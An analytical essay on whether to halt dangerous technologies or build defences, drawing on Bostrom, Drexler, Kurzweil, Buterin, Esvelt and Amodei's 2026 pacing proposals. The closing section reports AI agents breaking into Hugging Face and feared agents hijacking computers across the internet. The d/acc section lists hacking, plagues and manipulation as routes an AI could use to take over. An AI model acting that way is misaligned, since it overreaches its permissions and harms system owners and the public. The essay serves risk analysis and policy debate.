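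All this supports doubt about voluntary halts, but it also gives each group a reason to hold back. A group that alone wants to proceed has learned that everyone else, with judgement that may be just as good, thinks the project is a mistake. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize, so sensible bidders offer less than they think it is worth. A group should likewise judge the project's worth by assuming that its own estimate is the highest. In their model with four groups, the best policy is to act only if the expected benefit is as large as a typical error in the estimates. If such caution led each of the 20 groups to cut its chance of proceeding from 5 percent to 1 percent, the chance that anyone went ahead would fall from 64 to about 18 percent.

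The 64 percent figure depends on the groups deciding independently. Laboratories that read the same journals and consult the same advisers will tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case where all 20 always make the same decision, the chance that any group proceeds is 5 percent, but if one proceeds, all 20 do.

A more awkward objection comes from history. If scientists should always defer to the majority, Galileo should have stopped promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun. Bostrom and colleagues called this implication embarrassing and admitted that following their principle might not have improved the past. They suggested in reply that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who failed. They also thought that scholars in Galileo's time were too deferential for other reasons, so some extra defiance did good. A forum post titled *The Unilateralist’s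 “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites their admission against them.

Armstrong offers a better way to decide when the curse matters. A researcher who is too hopeful about a malaria drug does little harm, because the drug goes through years of testing before patients receive it. The curse is dangerous where society has no such safeguards, and Armstrong names three cases: rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. Joy's self-copying machines and engineered plagues fit this description far better than Galileo's astronomy.

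In the example with 20 groups, a voluntary halt stops 95 percent of them on average, but at least one will probably continue. Whether the halt counts as a success depends on how much harm one project can do.

### Whether cheating pays

The curse applies to people who want the common good, whereas Buterin's claim that a halt is unstable is about rivals who want to win. Recent models of an AI race give conflicting results on that claim.

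*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) supports Buterin. It describes a "suicide region", the conditions under which rational competitors deploy a dangerous technology early even though the expected result is a loss. A higher risk of catastrophe enlarges this region instead of deterring the race. A country that expects its rival to go ahead will suffer the catastrophe anyway, so holding back gives it little protection. The model suggests that even a serious warning, such as an AI system cutting off power to hospitals, would not change the outcome.

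*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) finds an exception. Pausing can be in a country's own best interest if it is far enough ahead to expect to win and fears catastrophe more than losing to a rival.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates how confident of winning a country would need to be before breaking an agreement. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 1 to the country, winning the race is worth 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe is worth 0. With a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, breaking the agreement is worth 0.9 × 1.5, or 1.35, times the chance of winning. This exceeds 1 only if the chance of winning is above about 74 percent, or odds of roughly three to one.

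The result is very sensitive to the value of winning. The paper considers 1.5 reasonable, but says that countries that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size would put the value between 2 and 10. A 56 percent chance of winning would be enough for a country to cheat if the value were 2, and an 11 percent chance would be enough if it were 10. Nobody knows which figure best describes a real government, and leaders of the same country might choose differently.

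*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that when a country decides to race, its adversary becomes more likely to race too, so the country should not treat the adversary's behaviour as fixed. Fukuyama made a related point when he warned that believing nobody can control technology could become self-fulfilling. Buterin's claim is therefore most convincing where the potential gain is very large and each side already expects the other to cheat, and weaker where governments fear the technology more than they fear each other.

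### How advocates of a halt can reply

An advocate of relinquishment can accept that some people will cheat and still argue that partial compliance buys time. Buterin agrees in at least one case. If liability rules for AI proved too weak, he would support the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. He would leave the rest available so that governments would not have to put kill switches in people's laptops or use force against small countries. He thinks a year of emergency effort could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

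The strength of this reply depends on the technology. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom noted that imperfect rules may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, because a few violators do limited damage. But with machines that copy themselves in the wild, a single breach could be fatal. An imperfect halt can still make disaster less likely in any given year, but the remaining risk accumulates, and a 1 percent chance each year becomes a 63 percent chance over a century. Such a halt therefore makes sense for these technologies only if people use the extra time to build defences or improve compliance.

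Advocates can also say that secret work is slower and poorer. Secret projects cannot recruit openly or ask outside experts to check their results, and unusual purchases may expose them. These obstacles lower k, which has to include the chance that a secret project fails. Suppose secrecy makes a project five times as likely to cause a catastrophe if it succeeds, but only a third as likely to succeed. Then k is about 1.7 instead of 5. With 90 percent of projects stopped, a catastrophe would have to become six times as bad before the halt did net harm. If secrecy hinders a project enough, k falls below 1.

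Secrecy is probably a large handicap for work that needs a conspicuous data centre and a small one for work that needs an ordinary laboratory. Cascio believed that even moderately sophisticated groups could already do cutting-edge research, which would make secrecy less of an obstacle. Past cases of renounced weapons and halted research are better evidence than intuition.

The broadest reply is that the underground argument also seems to count against laws that are plainly worth having. Fukuyama pointed out that every country bans murder and murders still happen, yet nobody takes this as a reason to repeal the law. No system of regulation prevents every violation, but an imperfect one can still do some good.

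This is a good answer to More's complaint that universal agreement is impossible, but it only partly answers Kurzweil. Murder laws don't stop every murderer, but they don't make the ones they fail to stop more dangerous. The prohibition of alcohol is closer to Kurzweil's concern, since it left drinkers buying uninspected liquor. Fukuyama's other examples are more useful to advocates of a halt. He listed nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles, and chemical and biological agents among the technologies that governments control well enough to prevent anyone from freely developing or trading them. A secret weapons programme may well be more dangerous than an open one, but few people would conclude that governments should let anyone make nerve agents openly.

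## The case for building detection and defence

The argument that a halt would drive development underground is a reason to doubt that it would work, but does not make continued development safer. Opponents of broad relinquishment therefore also need to identify defences that people could build and give some reason to expect them to be ready in time. Drexler sketched such a programme in 1986, Kurzweil turned it into a list of things for governments to fund, and Buterin added a theory of how defence affects politics. The most detailed plans today are for defending against pandemics.

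### Drexler's active shields

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler conceded that dangerous replicators would be far simpler to design than systems that could stop them, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. Engineers would also need assemblers to build these defences, and by the time they had assemblers, dangerous replicators would already be possible. He therefore expected the threat to exist for a period before the defences were ready.

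Drexler suggested several measures, which he described as delaying tactics. The public would receive limited assemblers, which make only what their designers programmed them to make and cannot copy themselves without limit. Researchers would run experiments inside sealed laboratories the size of a thumb, which let information out but incinerate their contents if anyone tries to open them. The developers might also destroy the records of how they made the first assemblers. Drexler expected other groups to build assemblers eventually.

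Drexler also wanted to use the sealed laboratories to develop shields. A fixed wall is useless once somebody gets through it, so he wanted an automated defence that could cope with whatever an intelligent enemy designed. Engineers and hobbyists would run a miniature arms race, building both attackers and defenders and setting them against each other. They would then test the best shields in Earthlike habitats in space.

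His evidence that shields are possible came mostly from biology. Molecular defences have held out against molecular invaders for a billion years, though with many failures. Defenders also fight on home ground, where they have stockpiles, allies and local knowledge. This is decent evidence that defence against replicators is possible in principle, but weaker evidence that it would be ready in time, because immune systems evolved over many generations in which individuals died while the species survived.

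Drexler relied on a head start to give defenders time to build the shield. He assumed that one "leading force", preferably an alliance of democracies, would get assemblers first. With automated engineering, it might do a million years' worth of design work in one year. It would probably also use its military advantage to stop rivals from catching up, so the shield would face only what an attacker could build in secret.

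Much of the optimism about the scheme depends on that lead. Drexler thought the outcome of an open arms race between powers with assemblers would be hard to predict. But if one power gets that far ahead, everyone else has to rely on its good behaviour, and he accepted that this meant coping with a greater concentration of power than any in history. The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* calls a later version of the idea "multipolar active shields", which suggests that many parties would control the shields.

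### Kurzweil and the computer virus

Kurzweil argued in 2005 that broad relinquishment appeals to people partly because they imagine future dangers arriving in today's unprepared world. He expected defences to develop along with the dangers, and used computer viruses as his test case. When viruses first appeared, some people feared that they would become sophisticated enough to destroy the networks they infected. By his account, programmers instead responded to each new virus and gradually got better at spotting them early, creating a technological immune system without any grand design. Viruses still did damage, but Kurzweil judged it a small fraction of the benefit of computers. He thought this defence had worked because responsible people could freely learn how viruses operate.

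An obvious objection is that computer viruses rarely kill anyone. Kurzweil replied that some could, because software already ran emergency call centres, intensive-care monitors and aircraft. He also thought that the harmlessness of most viruses strengthened his case, since it makes people more willing to release them and society less determined to stop them. He expected that fewer people would create a lethal replicator and that society would try much harder to stop it.

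This is plausible about motives, but it leaves out how the defence improved. Security companies studied each outbreak and issued a fix, and users restored their files. A society can learn this way only if it survives the early failures, and Joy doubted that it would. The analogy therefore suits a disease that spreads over weeks better than the ninety-minute nanobot attack that Kurzweil himself described. He agreed that the immune system would have to be in place before such an attack. Freitas proposed building it from widespread surveillance and factories that could make defenders but not copy themselves. Kurzweil expected that the defenders would eventually need to replicate too, which makes Joy's worry about an "autoimmune" attack more serious.

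Kurzweil was less confident about defending against biological threats than software ones, and he blamed regulation. Developers of antiviral drugs must wait for regulatory approval, while terrorists need none. He estimated that regulation delayed new health technologies in America by five to ten years. Researchers also cannot ethically infect people with a bioweapon to test a treatment, so he wanted defensive medicines approved faster, using animal tests and simulations in place of these human trials. He had also urged Congress to spend tens of billions of dollars a year on defences. Most of the money would go first to general-purpose antiviral drugs, because there would be no time to develop a remedy for each new germ.

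If defensive work had lighter rules, someone would have to decide what counts as defensive, and every developer would have a reason to call their work defensive. Faster approval also lets more harmful drugs through. Kurzweil accepted that biomedical research should be as safe as possible, but thought regulators gave far too much weight to a few well-publicized deaths compared with the many people who die waiting for treatments.

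He did not expect any of this to work against a hostile AI more intelligent than people, because a greater intelligence would always find a way around the measures of a lesser one. The best he could suggest was to promote liberty and tolerance in society and hope that AI systems would absorb them. He admitted that this sounded vague.

### Buterin's d/acc

Buterin set out d/acc in *My techno-optimism* (2023), partly in response to "effective accelerationists", who want to speed up technology in general. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. Buterin shares the accelerationists' view that technology has done far more good than harm, but he does not think the profit motive will steer it in the right direction. For example, the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar panels became cheap after decades of research by people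 worried about the climate.

He divides defence into four domains:

| Domain | Threat | Examples of defences |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Attacks on people, supplies and infrastructure | Missile defence, satellite internet, local production that can survive a break in supply chains |
| Biological | Natural and engineered disease | Air filtering, germicidal light, early detection, open-source vaccines |
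| Cyber | Digital attacks where people can easily agree who the attacker is | Hardened operating systems, secure chips in phones, cryptography |
| Information | Deception, where people often disagree about who the attacker is | Community Notes, prediction markets |

Someone who empties a stranger's digital wallet is clearly a thief, but in a political dispute each side may accuse the other of lying. Community Notes, a fact-checking feature on Twitter, addresses this by showing the notes that users from across the political spectrum approve. Among physical defences, Buterin considers resilient infrastructure more underrated than missile defence, because most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains.

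Buterin thinks easy defence favours decentralization because it allows people to live without a strong ruler. His main example is Switzerland, whose mountains have helped it survive among powerful neighbours with a weak central government. He sees the opposite on the open steppe of Eurasia, where invasion was easy. The same logic applies to technology. Governments have less reason to invade people's privacy in pursuit of hackers if computers are secure, and less reason to go after people who spread a disease if vaccines arrive quickly.

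Buterin also draws an argument for defence from Gitcoin Grants, a scheme that funds projects connected to Ethereum according to how many people donate to them. Some early winners were controversial Twitter personalities, so he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding. Lots of people hated the idea. He concluded that groups without a central authority are much worse at punishing harm than at rewarding good work. Defensive technology helps such groups because it blocks harm without requiring them to decide whom to punish.

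The geographical argument is suggestive at best, since Buterin chose the cases and mountains have sheltered warlords as well as democracies. The point about substitution is stronger, since spam filters do reduce the need to prosecute spammers. But Buterin himself notes that the need to keep out spam has left email in the hands of a few large providers. Some defences concentrate power, which is why d/acc makes decentralization a separate requirement.

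In *d/acc*, his 2025 follow-up, Buterin explained what goes wrong when people drop one of the three elements:

- **Without defence**, spreading technology widely may prevent a dictatorship by one particular group, but attack remains easy. Catastrophe is then a constant risk, and so is the rise of a self-appointed protector who never gives up power.
- **Without decentralization**, the authority in charge of safety can itself become the danger. Buterin's example is Covid, where government-funded research may have started the pandemic and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne.
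- **Without acceleration**, people lose the benefits of progress, and whoever cheats gets ahead.

Drexler's leading force is close to the second case. The evidence from Covid is mixed, because the origin of the virus is still disputed. The slow recognition of airborne spread is a better example, since it shows how one central mistake can misdirect precautions around the world.

The criticism of the 2023 essay that Buterin took most seriously was that if superintelligence is only a few years away, there may not be time to build all these defences, so governments must also slow the dangerous work. His environmental examples have a similar weakness, because smog and ozone loss did harm for decades before anyone fixed them. In response to the criticism, he backed liability rules and an emergency hardware pause, but only as stopgaps. In the longer run he still relied on defence, because he thought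 an AI trying to take over would have to hack computers, release a plague or manipulate people, and d/acc covers all three. Kurzweil's doubt applies here too, since these defences would help against an AI somewhat more capable than its opponents, but perhaps not against one that could invent a fourth route.

### A biological defence, layer by layer

*Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022) turned the defensive idea into a plan for protecting against deliberate pandemics. Kevin Esvelt is a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who devised a method for spreading engineered genes through wild populations. He expected that within a decade tens of thousands of people would be able to start a pandemic on their own if researchers kept identifying suitable viruses and publishing the results. Because some attackers want mass death and cannot be deterred, he looked for measures that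 would work regardless of the attacker's motives.

Esvelt's plan includes delay. He proposed a treaty, modelled on the nuclear test ban, against the handful of experiments that reveal whether a virus could cause a pandemic. This is fine-grained relinquishment, intended to gain time for the defences. Esvelt wrote that the delaying policies would cost governments nothing and hardly slow science, but this is difficult to reconcile with his proposals for outside security reviews and compulsory insurance, which somebody would have to pay for.

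Many laboratories buy custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers, who can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Screening catches people who have the skill to misuse a known virus but depend on a supplier for the DNA. It misses natural outbreaks, threats not on the list, and well-resourced groups that can make their own DNA. Esvelt estimated that secure, universal screening could reduce unauthorized access more than a hundredfold.

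In 2022 screening was far from universal. Members of a voluntary industry group supplied about 80 percent of the market, but nobody regularly checked that they kept to the standard. Screening software raised so many false alarms that companies had to pay experts to review orders, which gave other suppliers a reason not to screen. Benchtop synthesis machines could take orders away from the large suppliers altogether. Esvelt proposed SecureDNA, a free automated service that checks encrypted orders, and a law requiring every supplier and machine to use such a system. Buterin might object that the service is centralised, though the encryption would at least protect customers' secrets.

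**Monitoring wastewater.** People infected with a virus shed its genetic material, and some of it ends up in sewage. A targeted test can detect small amounts of a particular virus, but it misses anything its designers did not anticipate. Untargeted sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample. A computer then searches for fragments that become exponentially more common over time, as those from a spreading germ would, even if nobody had seen it before. This could reveal a slow, silent infection like HIV years before people fell ill. However, untargeted sequencing is less sensitive, because a new virus has to become fairly common before its fragments stand out from everything else in the sewage.

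Earlier detection is valuable because outbreaks grow by doubling. If cases double every 3 days, they double five times in 15 days, so a health service that detects the outbreak 15 days earlier starts with one thirty-second as many cases (2^5 = 32). It might have to trace the contacts of 100 people instead of 3,200. With a doubling time of 6 days, the same head start would reduce the number only about sixfold. Detection alone does not slow the spread, and if the health service does not act on the warning, the 100 cases become 3,200 fifteen days later.

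Esvelt estimated in 2022 that the United States could monitor sewage at all 328 of its ports of entry for under $1 billion a year. A basic network at major airports around the world might cost as little as tens of millions. Some years later, researchers were still studying how best to collect samples. SecureBio, which Esvelt co-founded, lists a 2024 comparison of sampling strategies and a 2025 paper on detecting viruses in indoor air on its *Find out more* page.

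**Protective equipment.** Esvelt's main concern about a very lethal pandemic was that frightened workers would stay at home and the supply of food, water and power would collapse. He therefore wanted to stockpile respirators for essential workers, who make up roughly a tenth of the American population. Unlike a vaccine, a good respirator works against any airborne germ. He roughly estimated that someone sharing a small room with a measles patient might face 10,000 infectious units of virus, and that a powered respirator, which blows filtered air into the wearer's mask, would cut this to between one and six.

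That is an enormous reduction, but a few units may still infect someone, and people can infect themselves while taking the equipment off. This layer also depends on detection, because the workers need a warning in time to put the equipment on. In 2022 nobody had yet developed equipment that was cheap, comfortable and reliable enough for Esvelt's purpose.

Ventilation, filters and germicidal light clean indoor air and so protect people who do not know an outbreak has begun, including those who would refuse to wear a mask. Esvelt was most hopeful about far-ultraviolet light, with wavelengths between 200 and 230 nanometres, which kills viruses and bacteria but does not penetrate the outermost layer of the skin or eyes. The early safety studies were encouraging but few, and one international body had declined to raise its exposure limit without more studies. Nobody had yet shown how much the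 light reduces transmission between people. Esvelt thought the available lamps would probably fail to contain a virus as contagious as measles, because such a virus can pass directly between two people in conversation.

**Rapid vaccines.** Scientists can now design a vaccine within a day of reading a virus's genome. Testing, manufacturing and distribution take much longer, and the American and G7 plans aimed for 100 days. Esvelt noted that the omicron variant of Covid infected a quarter of the United States and perhaps half of Europe in the 100 days after its sequencing. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises on careers, he added that a virus released at several airports would spread faster still. If cases doubled every 3 days and the growth never slowed, one infection would lead to more cases than there are people in the world within 99 days. Vaccines can still save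 people the first wave has not reached, but scientists have never managed to make one for some viruses, such as HIV.

Esvelt and Kurzweil disagree about where the money should go. Kurzweil put antiviral drugs first. Esvelt complained that over two-thirds of the funds requested under an American pandemic plan were for biomedicine, and preferred barriers that work even against an unidentified germ. Esvelt's argument is stronger for the first weeks of an outbreak. Medicine becomes more important afterwards, since few people would want to wear a respirator for years.

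No layer of defence has to be perfect, because an epidemic shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If that number starts at three, halving transmission with cleaner air lowers it to 1.5, and cutting the remaining transmission by 40 percent with masks and staying at home lowers it to 0.9. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that dies out this way, even though only about 60 percent of people follow the advice.

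The layers work best together when they fail for different reasons. Drexler illustrated this with a bridge that needs five cables, each of which snaps about once a year and takes a day to replace. With one spare the bridge lasts about ten years, but with five spares it lasts over ten million years, if the cables break independently. A vaccine and a targeted test can both fail against the same unfamiliar virus, but an air filter would still work, which is a good reason to fund both medicine and barriers.

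### Who would pay for it

Supporters of defence see money as the main difficulty in their own programme. Many defences are public goods, which benefit many people but are hard to sell. A sewage monitor in one airport protects people on other continents who will never pay for it. Governments could pay instead, but Kurzweil noted in 2005 that public health authorities had proposed a global watch for new pathogens for many years and never received adequate funding. Decentralization makes the problem worse because, as Buterin admits, avoiding central control makes many ordinary business models harder to use. In *d/acc* he wrote that the leading vaccine projects were still proprietary in 2025. His own biodefence fund, Balvi, exists because of an accidental windfall of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu.

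Some defences might attract private money. The start-up investor Entrepreneur First has a programme called def/acc, which 80,000 Hours mentioned when introducing its interview with Buterin. Esvelt expected employers to install germicidal lights because common infections cost the American economy about $2,000 per worker each year. At that rate, illness among ten workers sharing an office of 100 square metres would cost about $20,000 a year. Lamps for that space cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year at 2022 prices, so they would have to prevent at least half of the loss to pay for themselves, and they cannot prevent infections that workers catch at home. The business case therefore depends on cheaper lamps or more crowded rooms.

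Liability is another way to make private organisations pay. Buterin suggests holding the owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it and causes a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it. Esvelt would make research institutions buy insurance against disasters that kill ten million people or more, so that insurers put a price on risky experiments. No insurer could cover the full cost of a major pandemic, as Esvelt acknowledges, but the premium might still discourage the riskiest work.

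Buterin has put more effort into new ways of giving money away. Under quadratic funding, the method behind Gitcoin Grants, a project's share of a common pool depends on the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A hundred donations of $1 from different people produce a score of 10,000, while a single donation of $100 produces a score of 100. This rewards broad support, but it also favours popular projects and leaves little for useful background work.

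His later proposal, deep funding, asks jurors narrower questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. He prefers these because people judge large values badly. In one study, people offered about $80 whether it would save 2,000 birds or 200,000. AI models extend the jurors' answers to thousands of other comparisons, and the models whose answers best match the jury's get the most weight. Deep funding may improve how a fund divides its money, but the fund still has to raise that money some other way.

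The funding problem is less serious for detection than for the other layers. If a basic airport network costs tens of millions of dollars a year, one rich government or foundation could pay for all of it and still gain more than it spent, even if every other country used the warnings for free. Respirators are harder to fund. Esvelt put the cost of a stockpile at less than $300 per person, and a government would have to spend that money years before an emergency that might never come.

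## Positions that combine restraint with defence

Few careful writers on this subject argue only for restraint or only for defence. Esvelt wants a treaty against certain virus experiments to gain time for his defences, and Buterin would accept an emergency cut in the world's computing power. Even Joy helped to improve safety rules for developing nanotechnology. In May 2000, a month after his essay appeared, he joined a workshop discussion of the Foresight Institute's draft rules and suggested requiring developers to buy insurance. Neil Jacobstein, who led the session, worked the feedback into the next version.

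### Rules for self-copying machines

Twelve people, including Drexler and the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, had drafted the rules at a weekend workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. They modelled them on the safety guidelines that American biologists had followed for gene-splicing since the 1970s. Privately funded researchers had voluntarily submitted their experiments for review under those guidelines.

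The Foresight rules are a clear case of fine-grained relinquishment. The most important rule, which Kurzweil endorsed, bans replicators that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Anyone could have the finished products unless these threatened global security, but only developers who had accepted the rules would get the machinery to make them.

Many of the other rules are meant to prevent replicators from copying themselves outside the factory. In a later version, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006), Jacobstein explained that an autonomous replicator needs both the machinery and the instructions to build a copy of itself. Kurzweil's central server, an idea of Merkle's known as the broadcast architecture, stores the instructions outside the replicator and transmits them in encrypted form, so a machine that escapes cannot reproduce once it loses the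 signal. This would not work for living cells, which carry their own DNA, and Kurzweil considered this difference one way nanotechnology could be safer than biotechnology.

Designers could also make a replicator depend on an artificial "vitamin", a fuel or ingredient that does not exist in nature, or give it an expiry date. If a machine has to carry its own blueprint, the drafters wanted the blueprint encrypted so that a single copying error would turn all of it into nonsense. This would prevent replicators from evolving, because an error would produce a machine that does not work instead of a slightly different one that might copy itself better than the original.

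In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil made two exceptions to the ban on replicating in the wild. A worldwide immune system against rogue nanobots might need to replicate there, and so might probes travelling to other solar systems. The probes are a distant prospect, but the immune system is a large exception because whoever ran it would control the most dangerous kind of replicator.

Kurzweil also admitted that the guidelines would prevent accidents better than deliberate misuse. An attacker could alter a replicator so that it kept the broadcast codes and passed them on to its copies. Designers could give it too little memory for the full code, but the attacker could add more. Encrypting the codes would help for a while, though he noted that people had easily broken the copy protection on music files. He concluded that each safeguard works only up to a certain level of sophistication, and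 that defensive technology has to stay ahead. Jacobstein agreed that determined terrorists could, with considerable difficulty, turn a safe design into an autonomous replicator. He wanted regulation, monitoring and "immune responses" as well as built-in controls.

The drafters did not support a general ban. They argued that even a 99.99 percent effective ban would leave the technology to the 0.01 percent who ignored it, and that overly strict rules would drive research underground. By the break-even test, however, a ban that ended 99.99 percent of the danger would do net harm only if secrecy and weaker defences together made the remaining danger more than 10,000 times worse. The drafters' argument is much stronger if the 0.01 percent are the people most likely to build a weapon, because the ban would then stop nearly all developers but remove much less of the danger.

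For now the rules are voluntary, though their drafters hoped that later versions would form the basis of enforceable law, with random inspections and stiff penalties. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Zyvex was the first company to support them, in June 2000, and two of its scientists had helped to write them. In May 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill calling for a study of self-replicating machines, encryption and defensive technologies, but the final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible. Nobody knows how well the safeguards would work, because no replicator of this kind has been built.

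### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Differential technology development means delaying technologies that increase risk and speeding up those that reduce it, so that protection arrives first. Bostrom introduced the idea under a nearly identical name in *Existential Risks* (2002). He doubted that anyone could stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but thought people could influence how fast different technologies developed and perhaps in what order. In biotechnology, for example, he wanted to speed up work on vaccines, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons as long as possible.

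Bostrom later went further and conjectured that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology could provide. He called this the technology completion conjecture. Anders Sandberg discusses it in the book chapter *Differential Technology Development*. One of his examples is Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator, designed in the 1820s and mostly built by 1991.

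If the conjecture is true, relinquishment can only delay a technology, but the order in which technologies arrive still matters a great deal. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas.

The conjecture is hard to test because it has no deadline. A technology that nobody has built might still appear in a thousand years, and Babbage's machine is an example only because somebody eventually built it. The policy does not depend on the conjecture, because it makes sense to build the defence first even if some dangerous technologies could stay unbuilt forever.

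The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), thought Bostrom was too dismissive of bans. He compared imperfect bans to the locks on his house, which he finds useful even though they would not stop a determined burglar. He also questioned whether a technology's commercial potential is fixed. Opposition to nuclear power seems to have stopped or greatly delayed some kinds of reactor by making them expensive, without any direct ban.

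Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a tool for research funders and regulators. They took their inspiration from low-emission energy, and distinguished three kinds of technology that reduce risk. Sandberg, who was one of the co-authors, gives examples of each in his chapter:

- **Safety technologies** modify the risky technology itself. Carbon capture reduces the emissions of a fossil-fuel power plant, and electronic locks make it harder to misuse a nuclear weapon.
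- **Defensive technologies** reduce the harm without modifying the risky technology. Sandberg's example is seat belts and airbags, though these are arguably changes to the car. A vaccine against a whole class of dangerous viruses is a clearer case.
- **Substitute technologies** provide the same benefit with less risk, as when solar panels replace coal or newer chemicals replace those that destroy ozone.

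Solar power is another example of how early spending can change the order in which technologies develop. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 percent with every doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings reduce it to about 11 percent of the original price (0.8^10). The first modules were too expensive to compete with fossil fuels, so someone had to pay for the early doublings before ordinary market demand could drive sales.

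Nielsen's account of when markets produce safety helps explain where such spending is needed. After several crashes of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft, because passengers could see the danger and bore it themselves. Markets do much worse when the harm falls on other people, arrives late or is hard to measure. An engineered pandemic would have most of these features.

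Speeding up a defence requires less agreement than stopping a threat. Sandberg points out that the unilateralist's curse becomes a blessing when the project is good, because only one funder has to see its value. If 20 independent funders each have a 5 percent chance of recognizing a useful defence, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will fund it. Researchers also tend to resist new funding less than they resist restrictions.

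### Telling defence from offence in advance

All this assumes that funders can tell which technologies will reduce risk. Nielsen gives several examples where well-informed people disagree. A missile shield looks defensive, but it could also let its owner strike first with less fear of retaliation. Some of the people he spoke to thought connecting brains to computers was obviously defensive, because it could help people keep up with AI, while others thought it was obviously offensive, because companies or governments could use it to control people. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who plans to release the disease and wants to protect his own side.

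Governments have made serious mistakes of this kind. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. According to Sandberg, the authorities told Ufimtsev that the work had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in designing the stealth bomber.

Bostrom's own paper is perhaps the best example. In 2002, he listed surveillance and superintelligence among the technologies that seemed especially worth promoting. Miotti and Sanders want to ban superintelligence, but Bostrom thought it would shorten the dangerous period between the first nanotechnological weapons and adequate defences against them. Nielsen notes that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders.

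Sandberg replies that an unreliable judgement can still be useful. Solar power is fairly obviously good, and a new long-lived poison is fairly obviously bad. Prediction is easier when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology. For example, scientists could foresee that nuclear bombs would be far more destructive than ordinary ones because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly, since people can watch what happens and adjust.

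New encryption methods that can withstand quantum computers are a good candidate by these standards. Researchers know that a fully developed quantum computer would break nearly all current encryption, can say what a replacement has to do, and can have it ready beforehand. Sandberg expects the approach to work less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are varied and hard to predict.

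Nielsen did not resolve the problem, but suggested that independent people with different views regularly reassess whether a project still counts as defensive. Sandbrink and colleagues concluded only that people can sometimes foresee a technology's effects and sometimes change its timing. On this evidence, differential technology development is a good guide to funding specific protections, such as a respirator or a screening system, but a poor guide to whether a broad technology like AI should come sooner or later.

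### Slowing AI so that safety can catch up

Sandberg thought AI was so desirable that the most plausible way to avoid its risks was to develop ways to make it safe. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since argued that this work also needs more time. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, he called on AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly.

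Two developments had persuaded Amodei. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and in July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents, behaving just as badly, could hijack computers across the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is his personal estimate, and he gave no calculation for it.

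Amodei thought the 2023 proposals to pause AI made little sense, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of more capable ones. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he believed that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

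He proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI soon did the same.

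On 30 November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess the risks when they start to train a new model or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
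- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and an agency could make the wait longer.
- The government could block models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement that no human understands. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies could still use the new model for safety work during the wait, so the rule would favour defence over capability. Amodei preferred capability thresholds to limits on computing power, but did not suggest where to set them. A regulator would therefore have much the same trouble defining what the rule covers as it would under the superintelligence ban.

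Anthropic also voluntarily postponed the main training of its next model from November to at least January, though smaller-scale research continued, and began a trial of a 14-day waiting period. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from teams that train and run its models, and was moving over 100 more.

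Amodei called a full stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

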